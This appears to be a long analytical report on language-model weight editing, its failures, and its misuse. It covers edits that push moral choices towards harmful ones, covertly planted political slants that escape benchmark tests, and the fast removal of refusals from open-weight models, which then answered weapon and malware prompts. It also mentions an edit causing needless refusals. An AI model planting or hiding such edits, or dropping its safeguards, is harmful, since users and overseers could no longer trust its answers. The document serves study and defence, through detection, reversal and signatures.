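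ROME is much weaker on portability. *But is it really in Rome?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests, mostly on GPT-2. The edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome showed only when the prompt named the tower. A prompt about Rome's landmark brought up the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still put the tower in Paris. Another edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. An edit about where cheese comes from did not carry over to the word "fromage", though it sometimes affected cheddar and other named cheeses.

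These failures are unsurprising given the formula. W′ responds differently from W only to keys that overlap with k*, and a sentence about Paris that never mentions the tower may produce no such key. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. They also warn that an edited model guesses when it lacks information. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

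### Editing thousands of facts

Repeating ROME for each new fact lets the small disturbances add up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by largely the same group, introduced MEMIT, which calculates many edits together. Let K₁ hold the keys of all the new facts and let R hold the change that each one requires. The new matrix is then

W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C now includes a multiplier that sets how strongly to protect the old keys. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not insist that each new fact be stored exactly. It balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (1, 0.5), and the output for (0.8, 0.6) would shift by half as much as under ROME. MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by dividing the change among several layers.

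The researchers tested MEMIT on GPT-J with 10,000 real facts. The edits raised the model's score from about 26 per cent to 96.7 per cent on the edited questions and 89.7 per cent on rewordings. Its score on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When the researchers used ROME to make the same edits one after another, the model scored 21.0 per cent on the edited questions and 0.9 per cent on the unrelated ones. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J took about nine hours.

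MEMIT normally changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a range chosen with the help of causal tracing. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers picked out by causal tracing are not always the best ones to edit. Citing this finding, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) compared layers by experiment and settled on 2 to 4 for GPT-J.

Tracing and editing can point to different layers because tracing shows which activity the original answer depends on, while an edit only has to add a signal strong enough to change that answer. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so several layers may be able to supply that signal. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

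*AlphaEdit* (2024) limits the disturbance more strictly. Suppose K₀ holds the keys to protect and Δ is the change an editor wants to make to W. Before applying Δ, AlphaEdit multiplies it by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for the protected keys do not change. The directions P still allows are called the null space of the protected keys.

In the two-dimensional example, the edit already satisfies this condition if (0, 1) is the only key to protect. If (0.8, 0.6) also needs protection, no edit is possible, because the two keys together span the whole plane. Real keys have thousands of entries, which normally leaves some directions free for an edit. But the method has to estimate the protected keys from sample text, and it treats directions that the sample hardly uses as free. A fact whose key lies mostly along those directions has little protection.

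### Realistic questions

All these methods looked nearly perfect in early tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to ordinary use. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the model to give the right answer to each, and asked the question again. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual tests.

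That average understates ROME's performance because it includes GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added components instead of the original weights and succeeded only 1 and 22 per cent of the time. ROME's success rate fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent.

To explain the drop, Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions and changed one feature of the test at a time. The usual test gives the model the question alone. As the model predicts each word of its answer, the test supplies the correct earlier words, so one mistake cannot lead to another. It also cuts the answer off at the correct length and gives credit for partial matches. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it, and the figures are success rates in percent.

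| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another language model marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

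The last change lowered scores the most for all four methods. Edited models often gave the right answer but then kept generating text, repeating a name over and over or adding something false. One correctly gave April 1st as the answer to a question about April Fools' Day, then claimed that it ended at noon on April 2nd. The final row therefore understates how often the new fact is present in the model, but it is still the row that matters for a product, because users see the whole reply.

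The study also weakens the original case for ROME over fine-tuning. Across three models, ROME corrected 56 to 69 per cent of the wrong answers, and a form of fine-tuning corrected 56 to 61 per cent. On reworded questions, fine-tuning did better than ROME by about 15 points on Llama-2-7b-chat and 7 on Mistral-7b, and the two did almost equally well on Llama-3-8b. Single edits with any of the methods did little harm to unrelated answers.

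Results were much worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. Fine-tuning kept 23 to 53 per cent of its edits, depending on the model, but preserved no more than about 20 per cent of unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but almost none of the edits.

MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, as its designers intended, but it still scored below 30 per cent. The stricter test must explain some of the gap between this score and the 96.7 per cent reported for 10,000 facts. The models and questions also differed.

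### Damage to the rest of the model

Sometimes a single edit ruins a model. In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues used ROME to make CounterFact edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and took a perplexity above 1,000 as a sign of collapse. By that measure, 85 edits to GPT-J, 77 to GPT-2 XL and 21 to Llama2-7b caused collapse. In the worst Llama case, accuracy on a common-sense test with two options per question fell from 78 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would give. The edits that cause collapse can look harmless. One stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter left GPT-J unable to produce coherent text.

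Such cases are rare, and averages over many edits hide them. The usual locality test can also miss them. GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score after one edit that destroyed it, and a score of zero after another that left it working normally.

A software bug may have caused many of these collapses. The original ROME code handled keys inconsistently, so the 2025 study used a corrected version. When the same k* appears throughout the formula, the denominator of L scales the edit properly. If the code used (1, 0) in one place and (0.1, 1) in another, the denominator in the two-dimensional example would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the change to the weights would be ten times too large. In the 2024 study, the weights of a collapsed Llama model had indeed changed far more than those of a stable one.

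Repeated edits are a separate problem. When 107 of the hard cases were edited in sequence, nearly every combination of model and method collapsed within 60 edits. After 107 ordinary cases, ROME left Llama2-7b almost intact, with its score on a set of general-knowledge questions falling from 36.9 to 36.8 per cent, while MEMIT lowered it to 28.3. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports worse results for ROME on the same model. Most methods preserved the model's general abilities for fewer than 20 edits, and ROME was among those that then caused serious losses.

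*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a third figure for GPT-J, which declined slowly as MEMIT changed one fact after another, then broke down after about 1,400 edits. The number of edits before breakdown depends so heavily on the model, the method and the facts that a developer can't look up a safe limit. Li and colleagues found that after 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, models answered every prompt with random characters or nothing at all.

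Li and colleagues also conclude that editing significantly weakens safety, but their evidence is weak. They used one test of recognising toxic statements and one of common misconceptions, neither of which measures refusals. Many methods scored better again after 100 edits, which looks more like erratic output from a damaged model than a return of caution. It is still unclear whether correcting a few facts makes a model refuse less.

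Newer methods have raised these limits but not removed them. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) still treats AlphaEdit as representative of mainstream methods. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method that outperformed AlphaEdit over short runs of edits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new method's overall score fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 per cent after 40. The researchers say longer runs will need further development.

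*HiEdit* (2026) reports a test with 8,000 successive edits. On CounterFact, the competing methods that left unrelated facts unchanged did so largely because they failed to make the edits, as with GRACE. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) is more hopeful, and links stability over long runs of edits to a technique called lifelong normalisation.

### Correcting an outdated or private fact

A downstream developer who needs to correct an outdated fact should usually put the current one in the prompt. This leaves the weights alone, can be reversed at once and works with hosted models. The 2025 study did not test this approach, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may do better at answering questions. The drawback is that the software has to supply the fact whenever it is relevant, and anyone who receives only the weights will get the old answer.

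Editing makes more sense when the correction has to be in the weights themselves, for example in a model that runs offline. The evidence supports making a handful of edits, and the developer should expect some to fail. Keeping the original weights and applying all current corrections to them in one batch is safer than editing an already edited copy. Every correction needs checking with reworded and reversed questions and full-length answers. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity after each edit, a check for collapse that takes little compute. It would not detect lost refusals, so the developer should retest refusals separately.

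These results don't justify relying on weight edits for hundreds of corrections. Fine-tuning on varied examples is an alternative, but it can also damage other knowledge, as the run of 1,000 edits showed. Retraining the model on updated text would avoid making one change on top of another, but few downstream developers have the original data or could afford the training.

Meng and colleagues list private information among the mistakes that editing might fix, but private facts are harder to remove because ROME replaces one answer and does not delete what the model learned. If a developer changes the home address that a model gives for a named person, the model may still give the name when asked who lives at the original address, just as questions about Paris still brought up the Eiffel Tower. An instruction in the prompt not to reveal the address would be worse, since it would have to contain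 the address or rely on the model to recognise it.

Of the three options, only retraining without the private text removes the source of the information. A company that hosts the model can also filter its answers, but filtering doesn't affect copies of the weights. If the unedited model is already public, anyone can still ask it for the information. They could also compare the two versions to see what changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the rank-one form of a ROME edit may reveal the altered layer even without the original model.

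## Editing how a model behaves in moral choices

ROME made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by strengthening one answer to prompts about one subject. The same calculation can strengthen a chosen answer to a moral question. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour editing in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They used it to steer models towards both kinder and more harmful choices.

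### Editing a single choice

A behaviour edit can change what the model says it would do in a given situation. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either credit the other members or exaggerate their own part. An edit can also change whether the model judges a given action right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues sorted 1,001 scenarios from existing collections into three levels of difficulty. The easiest concern everyday social norms, and the next require judgements of fairly clear cases. The hardest are dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should agree to a family's request to end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak. The researchers edited nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 with 7 or 8 billion weights. They compared ROME, fine-tuning limited to chosen layers, and a prompt instruction that left the weights unchanged.

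ROME and limited fine-tuning were highly effective at producing the intended choice in the edited scenario, whether kind or harmful. Prompt instructions gave more varied results. The researchers also tried such instructions on 20 proprietary models, which followed the benevolent ones much more often than the malicious ones. Newer models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 resisted malicious instructions better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. Because a prompt doesn't change the weights, the results for proprietary models show only how readily each model follows instructions, although Huang and colleagues describe them as showing vulnerability to editing.

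Although the paper is about agents, the models only answered written questions. A model whose written answer is to credit its classmates might still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish. The scoring of the dilemmas is also debatable. In the euthanasia case, the "good" action is to refuse, and many people would disagree.

### How far one edit spreads

Huang and colleagues then made single edits and scored the models on many other scenarios. One edit could raise or lower the score at all three levels of difficulty, and changes to the weights generally affected the score more than instructions did. In a separate comparison on two Llama models, answers about justice and virtue were easier to edit than answers about duties.

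Under the study's definition, an edit succeeds only if the model's answers to all other inputs stay the same. The spread therefore counts as a failure of locality, even when the editor likes the resulting changes. A developer who edits a model to be more honest about group projects may also change what it says about medical ethics.

Some of the spread might come from edited models giving the same answer every time, rather than from a change of values. Many of the questions have two possible answers, each correct equally often, so a model that did this would score about 50 per cent. The ability tests provide some evidence against this explanation, because two of them also require "True" or "False" answers and their scores hardly changed. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five edits.

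| Version | Yes/no facts | Open factual questions | School mathematics | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| ROME, harmful edit | 61.8% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
| ROME, beneficial edit | 61.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning, harmful edit | 61.2% | 33.2% | 99.6% | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning, beneficial edit | 61.4% | 32.7% | 99.6% | 85.1% |

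No score moved by more than 1.2 points, so anyone comparing these scores would have no reason to suspect an edit. The mathematics column deserves little weight because the score looks implausibly high for a model of this size, especially since the prompt required a bare number with no working.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar table, but its figures for unsafe edits are identical to these, so they can't count as a replication. Its tests with false facts are more informative. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B gave the same answers as before to only 42 per cent of unrelated questions in a locality test, while its scores on the four ability tests moved by at most 1.3 points. The locality and ability tests may not have used the same number of edits, but the results suggest that a model's answers can change a great deal while its ability scores stay steady.

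### Reducing toxic answers

An editor who wants to stop a model giving harmful answers wants the edit to spread to other prompts. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called DINM that tries to do this from one example. ROME needs a named subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and a long manipulative prompt may not have one. DINM instead compares the model's internal activity on a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt and picks the layer where the two differ most. It then adjusts one matrix in that layer, in a few small steps, to make the safe reply more likely. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question.

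The researchers tested it with harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts, texts designed to get past a refusal. The share of safe replies rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 per cent for Mistral-7B, averaged over four tests with questions or attack prompts not used in the edit. Editing a randomly chosen layer worked less well, particularly on Mistral-7B.

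Part of this gain came from an instruction that DINM adds to the end of every prompt, telling the model to answer reasonable requests correctly. Wang and colleagues tested the instruction and the edit separately. The table shows the share of safe replies in the hardest test, where both the question and the attack prompt were new.

| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% | 48.7% |
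| Instruction only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Edit only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Both | 77.5% | 93.6% |

The instruction alone did better than the edit alone here. When the easier tests were included, the edit did better on average. Llama gave 82 per cent safe replies with the edit and 65 per cent with the instruction, while Mistral gave 80 and 72 per cent. But anyone who downloads the edited weights without the instruction gets only part of the protection.

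Wang and colleagues describe the loss of general abilities as relatively minor. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55.2 to 53.4 per cent for Llama and from 51.2 to 47.5 per cent for Mistral, and Mistral's score for summarising text fell by about a fifth. The edited Mistral also refused to answer some harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. DINM tended to make models repeat themselves.

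The paper also suggests that DINM erases the source of toxic answers, whereas ordinary safety training only bypasses it. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their measurements do not show that the source is erased. The estimated toxicity of the edited weights fell by 2.72 per cent.

### Editing as a patch between rounds of training

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) proposes edits as "surgical adaptations" to new risks that can appear between infrequent rounds of retraining, for example after a political change. Regular safety training would still provide the broad safeguards.

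The evidence supports the claim that editing is fast. DINM needs one example and a few steps of adjustment, so a developer could apply it the day a fault is found. It is harder to defend calling the edits "surgical", since single behaviour edits changed answers to unrelated moral questions and DINM caused needless refusals. A developer would have to retest the whole model after a patch, which offsets some of the time saved.

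Edits can also be lost when developers fine-tune the model afterwards, as they often do. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material removed some factual edits. Training all the weights removed many more than training a small add-on did, and the share lost grew with the number of edits. But fine-tuning GPT-2 XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised the edits' success rate by 3.4 points. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also reports that edits can disappear even when the new training text never mentions the edited fact.

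AlphaEdit's edits were easier to remove than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit makes its edits less disruptive by storing new facts in little-used directions, but the researchers suspect that later training can easily overwrite those directions.

These durability studies tested edits to facts, so they don't show how long a safety edit would last. But they give a developer good reason to repeat the safety tests after any later training, and to cover the fault in the next round's training examples. Edits can also accumulate. Li and colleagues studied long runs of edits and concluded that existing methods were impractical for models in production. An edit is best used as a temporary fix for one urgent fault, preferably on a hosted model, where the developer can withdraw it.

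Researchers are still testing whether edits can patch faults in narrower fields. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests them on models that write insecure software. It applies each edit even where the model's code was already secure, so the tests can also detect damage to code that already worked.

### The argument that editing is dangerous

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the qualities that make editing useful for repairs also make it useful for sabotage. Editing takes little computation and often needs only one example. Changing ten facts in a 7-billion-weight Llama model with MEMIT took under three minutes. Edits are hard to notice because the edited model runs at the same speed and behaves normally on most inputs. Edited models are also easy to share because public platforms accept uploads without checking how the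 models were altered.

Researchers have demonstrated harmful edits, including ones that weaken refusals or plant false claims. Youssef and colleagues imagine someone publishing a model that is better at summarising news but also contains edits that favour one political side. A journalist who used it might pass the slant on to readers who never knew a model was involved. Anyone who noticed an odd statement would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake.

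One of three objections that Youssef and colleagues answer is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. They reply that researchers have fixed many of the failures. Damage also matters less to an attacker, who needs only one edit that works and can discard the copies that break, than to a developer who needs to correct hundreds of facts.

Another objection is that most people use proprietary models, whose owners control the weights. Youssef and colleagues respond that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer to run open models themselves, and that an employee could tamper with a proprietary model.

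The last objection, that unedited models already contain biases and errors, is harder to dismiss. Youssef and colleagues answer that an edit can be more targeted and may escape tests that look for broad patterns. But an attacker could also use fine-tuning, which corrected single answers about as well as ROME in realistic tests. The danger comes from trusting weights of unknown origin, whatever method was used to change them. Youssef and colleagues' proposal fits this view, since they propose checking all claimed model updates, including fine-tuning.

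Users cannot tell from a familiar name and good benchmark scores that a model is unaltered. Anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name, and Llama-3-8B's ability scores barely changed after edits that made its moral choices worse.

### Detecting and reversing edits

Most detectors need more access to a model than an ordinary user has. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity and the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The classifiers reliably separated edited from unedited facts across two models and four editing methods. But the user has to supply the facts to check, and the study left open how to tell whether a model has been edited at all. Mao and colleagues found that such detectors do not work well on editing methods they were not trained on.

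*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, by four of the researchers who wrote the position paper, works from the edited weights, without a list of suspect facts. Its tracing method trains part of the model to name the new answer, such as "Rome", from the altered matrix alone. Its reversal method treats that matrix as a sum of simple rank-one matrices. A ROME edit tends to be concentrated in the few largest of these, so deleting them can remove the edit. The table gives the results for single ROME edits.

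| Model | New answer identified | Original answer restored | New answer still given after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Reversing edits did not visibly harm Llama-3-8B's performance on six language tests. However, an answer counted as restored if its first token matched the original answer's, so the rest could still differ. After reversal, one Qwen model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

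Tracing is less practical than its accuracy suggests. The researchers trained it on 600 versions of the matrix, each with a different known edit. A defender who had the original model to make these versions from could simply compare it with the edited one. Tracing also depends heavily on the editing method, and it identified under 3 per cent of the new answers inserted with AlphaEdit.

Reversal needs neither training nor the original weights, which makes it more useful for a downloaded model that may have been edited. These results show that it can often undo single ROME edits, although Mao and colleagues say that changes to the weights are difficult to undo without the original. The user still has to know which matrices to change and how many components to delete. The best number of components ranged from 11 to 15 for ROME and reached 2,162 for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, where reversal restored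 64 per cent of the answers. With 1,000 MEMIT edits made together, it restored between 47 and 67 per cent, depending on the model.

The tracing study also looked for signs that a model had been edited at all. Deleting the largest components changed the output of edited models more often than that of unedited ones, even on unrelated text. This is a difference between averages, so someone checking a single downloaded model would need to know how often the test flags an unedited model by mistake. The experiments covered only edits to facts, so they don't show whether the same methods can find an edit to a moral choice.

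### What checksums and signatures prove

Checking for changes is much simpler when the original developer has published a cryptographic checksum, a short string that a program calculates from every bit of a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and with a modern checksum nobody can feasibly build an altered file that produces the original string. If a download matches the developer's checksum, no one has edited or pruned the file since the developer published it.

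The user has to get the checksum from a trustworthy place, because whoever uploads an altered model can publish a matching checksum beside it. A digital signature reduces this problem. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The user still needs to know whose key it is, and anyone who steals the key could use it to sign altered models.

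Neither check shows that the file is safe. A developer can sign a model that is biased or that an employee has already altered. A valid signature also does not confirm the publisher's account of how they trained or modified the model.

Quantising or pruning a model for a small device changes its checksum, just as a malicious edit does, so a mismatch doesn't prove sabotage. The downstream developer can sign the new file, which shows who released it but not what they changed. If they also name the exact original and publish the software and settings they used, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare checksums, provided it gives identical results every time. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, so users of a fine-tuned model usually have to rely on the developer's word and their own tests.

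Customers of a hosted service can't make these checks, because they never receive the file. Even a matching file would not rule out changes made through the prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) studies cases in which someone secretly adds text to a user's question to change the answer without changing any weights.

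## Models altered to drop DeepSeek's censorship or to stop refusing

In 2025 two companies altered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, so that it would answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Other people have published thousands of altered copies of open-weight models that refuse few or no requests, even for help with serious crimes. Both kinds of alteration depend on the freedom to change a model's weights without asking its developer.

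### Two altered versions of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), R1 evades questions on subjects such as Taiwan and the Chinese army's 1989 crackdown on protests in Tiananmen Square, and it promotes the state's account of history and politics. Altering the model to stop the evasions could therefore leave the slanted answers in place.

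Many people outside China use Chinese open-weight models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026).

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, its altered version of R1, in February 2025. eWeek reported that the company said it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship. It did this by training the model further, and kept it at full size. According to *R1 1776*, a secondhand directory entry on There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, gathered about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained the model on answers that included the reasoning behind them.

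All the published results are Perplexity's own. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This is better than searching for stock refusal phrases, because a grader can recognise a polite reply that avoids the question. But the test measures evasion, not the accuracy and lack of bias that Perplexity also promises in the model card, so a model that had exchanged one political slant for another could pass.

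Perplexity also ran several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which R1 1776 performed "on par" with the original. Two models can have equal average scores and still answer many questions differently, so the company goes a little too far in concluding that the change had no impact on the model's core reasoning.

The model card for R1 1776 does not report how often the model refuses harmful requests. Perplexity trained it on political questions, not questions about crimes, so it may still refuse harmful requests as before. However, even fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened Llama 2's refusals, and Perplexity's published tests do not rule out the same effect in R1 1776.

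Anyone who doubts the company's claims can at least download the weights and test them. The model's page showed 57,030 downloads in one month and listed 11 further fine-tuned versions and 12 quantised ones. Each of these versions needs its own test, since fine-tuning or quantisation might bring back some of the censorship.

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed models, used a different method for R1 Slim in November 2025. It compresses models with tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that replaces a large table of numbers with several smaller, linked tables. The company says it removed more than 300 billion of R1's weights and also located and removed the weights that stored restrictions on political topics. It then retrained the model to restore its accuracy, a step it calls healing.

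Multiverse says this halved the memory the model needs. Removing exactly 300 billion weights would leave 371 billion, or 55 per cent of the original. If each remaining weight takes up the same space as before, the number removed must be closer to 336 billion.

The company tested R1 Slim's ability on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, reading and school mathematics, and reports a "minimal" loss of accuracy. In the same announcement, it claims that R1 Slim maintains accuracy on all deep reasoning tasks, but these tests are too easy to show that. The tests also omit programming, one of R1's main strengths. In Xu and colleagues' pruning experiments, commonsense scores were a poor guide to lost coding ability, so the six benchmarks might not reveal such a loss in R1 Slim.

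Multiverse says extensive tests found that the censorship no longer affected the model's answers. Futurism's *AI Uncensored*, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions two of the sensitive subjects, the Tiananmen Square massacre and comparisons of President Xi Jinping to Winnie-the-Pooh. *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*, another second-hand summary, by fleahunter, says that OpenAI's GPT-5 was used to judge the answers and that Multiverse found them as factual as those of Western models. Comparison with Western models is a reasonable standard for questions about a well-documented massacre, but a weaker one for questions on which those models have slants of their own.

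Multiverse makes a stronger claim than Perplexity about other refusals. It says that R1 Slim's core safety filters "remain intact" and that the process did not alter R1's safety systems or alignment behaviour. It gives no figures, and the claim is hard to accept without them because the company removed almost half of the network and then retrained the rest. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* found that the refusals that return after such retraining depend on the text used, and Multiverse does not name its text.

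Multiverse Computing later made a similar claim about an altered version of Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The company says it removed the political refusals while preserving safety, performance and the model's architecture. Because the architecture did not change, this model would offer a cleaner test of whether political refusals can be removed while other refusals remain. A researcher would only have to send the same harmful requests to the original and altered versions and compare the refusals.

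The company says it has documented every step for others to review, and that a committee of its own experts and outside advisers oversees the work. But it offers R1 Slim through its own hosted service and Amazon's marketplace, so outsiders can query the model more easily than they can examine its weights. Neither company cites an independent test of its altered R1.

### Public copies without refusals

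Anyone can remove nearly all of an open-weight model's refusals in a few minutes, because those refusals depend on a small part of what the network has learned. Two news investigations in May 2026 tried to measure how often people do it. The Financial Times conducted one with Alice, an AI safety company, and The Irish Times republished the results as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The American broadcaster NPR conducted the other, which WXXI News carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The developer in the table below wrote a popular program for removing refusals.

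| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Models altered with the program since its release in 2025 | More than 3,500 | Its developer, in The Irish Times |
| Downloads of those models | 13 million | Its developer, in The Irish Times |
| Models altered by the most common method and listed on Hugging Face | More than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | WXXI News |
| Time to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | Financial Times reporters, in The Irish Times |
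| Time between the release of Google's Gemma 4 and the removal of its safeguards | Under 90 minutes | The program's developer, in The Irish Times |
| Equipment needed | A laptop costing about $400 | The head of Alice, in WXXI News |

The time figure is the best supported, because the reporters altered Llama 3.3 themselves and needed no specialist hardware. The download count is the least certain, because it comes from someone with an interest in the program's success and because one person can download the same model many times.

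Listings on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, show a tenfold increase in about two years, but they don't show how many different models people have altered. The site lists converted copies separately, such as the 12 quantised versions of R1 1776, so one alteration can appear many times. But the count leaves out models that people altered by other methods, published elsewhere or kept to themselves. The program's 3,500 models probably overlap with the 6,000, so the two figures can't be added.

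Removing a model's refusals used to take more skill. The head of Alice told NPR that it was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that it used to take a more informed and persistent person. Downloading a model that has already been altered takes even less knowledge than altering one.

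The Financial Times and Alice found that altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. They did not report how accurate the answers were or how much general ability the models had lost. The Llama 2 experiments suggest that selectively removing refusals can cause only a modest loss of ability. An altered model, like any language model, may still give a confident but wrong answer about a weapon.

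Nobody knows how much harm these copies have done. They run on people's own computers, so the original developers can't see what anyone asks them. NPR found scattered cases, including a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used such a model to research an attack. The evidence about fraud and hacking is more systematic. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes an analysis of 212 real cases that identified eight language models behind criminal services. Those services produced phishing emails, fake websites and code for attacking software, and some ran on models without refusals.

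Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worried less about the information altered models provide than about their encouragement. He described altered models that responded enthusiastically to a plan for violence, which could push an isolated person further. A test that only counts refusals would not detect this change in tone.

People also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A security company may need one to study attacks, and Hunter said police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. The program's developer compares a language model to a search engine and objects that a few large companies decide what everyone else may ask. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

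### Hugging Face's policy and practice

Hugging Face decides which of these copies stay on its site. Its revised content policy, described in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), made consent the central value, both in what users see and in how models represent people's identities. The company said it preferred to let uploaders and critics settle disputes together, "intervening only when necessary".

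The May 2026 version of Hugging Face's policy bans content designed to damage or break into computer systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas' summary, the policy also prohibits all sexual material involving minors and requires uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk before they publish anything that others could use to generate such material or terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and users can appeal.

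None of these rules bans a model simply because it has lost its refusals. A general-purpose model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but so will some ordinary coding models, and neither was necessarily "designed" for it. The duty to reduce risk before uploading applies more clearly, because removing a model's refusals takes away one of the protections against the material that the rule names. On a strict reading, that duty could cover most of the 6,000 copies, unless their uploaders added another safeguard.

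Hugging Face could also remove these altered models without relying on any listed category. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets it moderate other content in response to new challenges from advances in machine learning. The clause contains no criteria and no commitment to give notice. Many copies were still on the site in May 2026, so the company had not used either rule against them as a class.

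Hugging Face has also removed models for other reasons. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping But Not of Biden* reports that the site took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. A co-founder who removed one of them cited a ban on political uses in the terms of some underlying software, as well as Hugging Face's rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of President Biden's voice stayed up. Broad discretion lets a platform react to new risks, but here it led to different treatment of two politicians.

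Removing these models from platforms would have a limited effect. People who have already downloaded a copy would keep it, and anyone with the original weights could make another in minutes. The program's developer told NPR that he was preparing in case platforms took such models down. Removal would still make a finished copy harder to get for people who do not know where else to look, though it is unclear how much difference that would make.

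### The case for open weights

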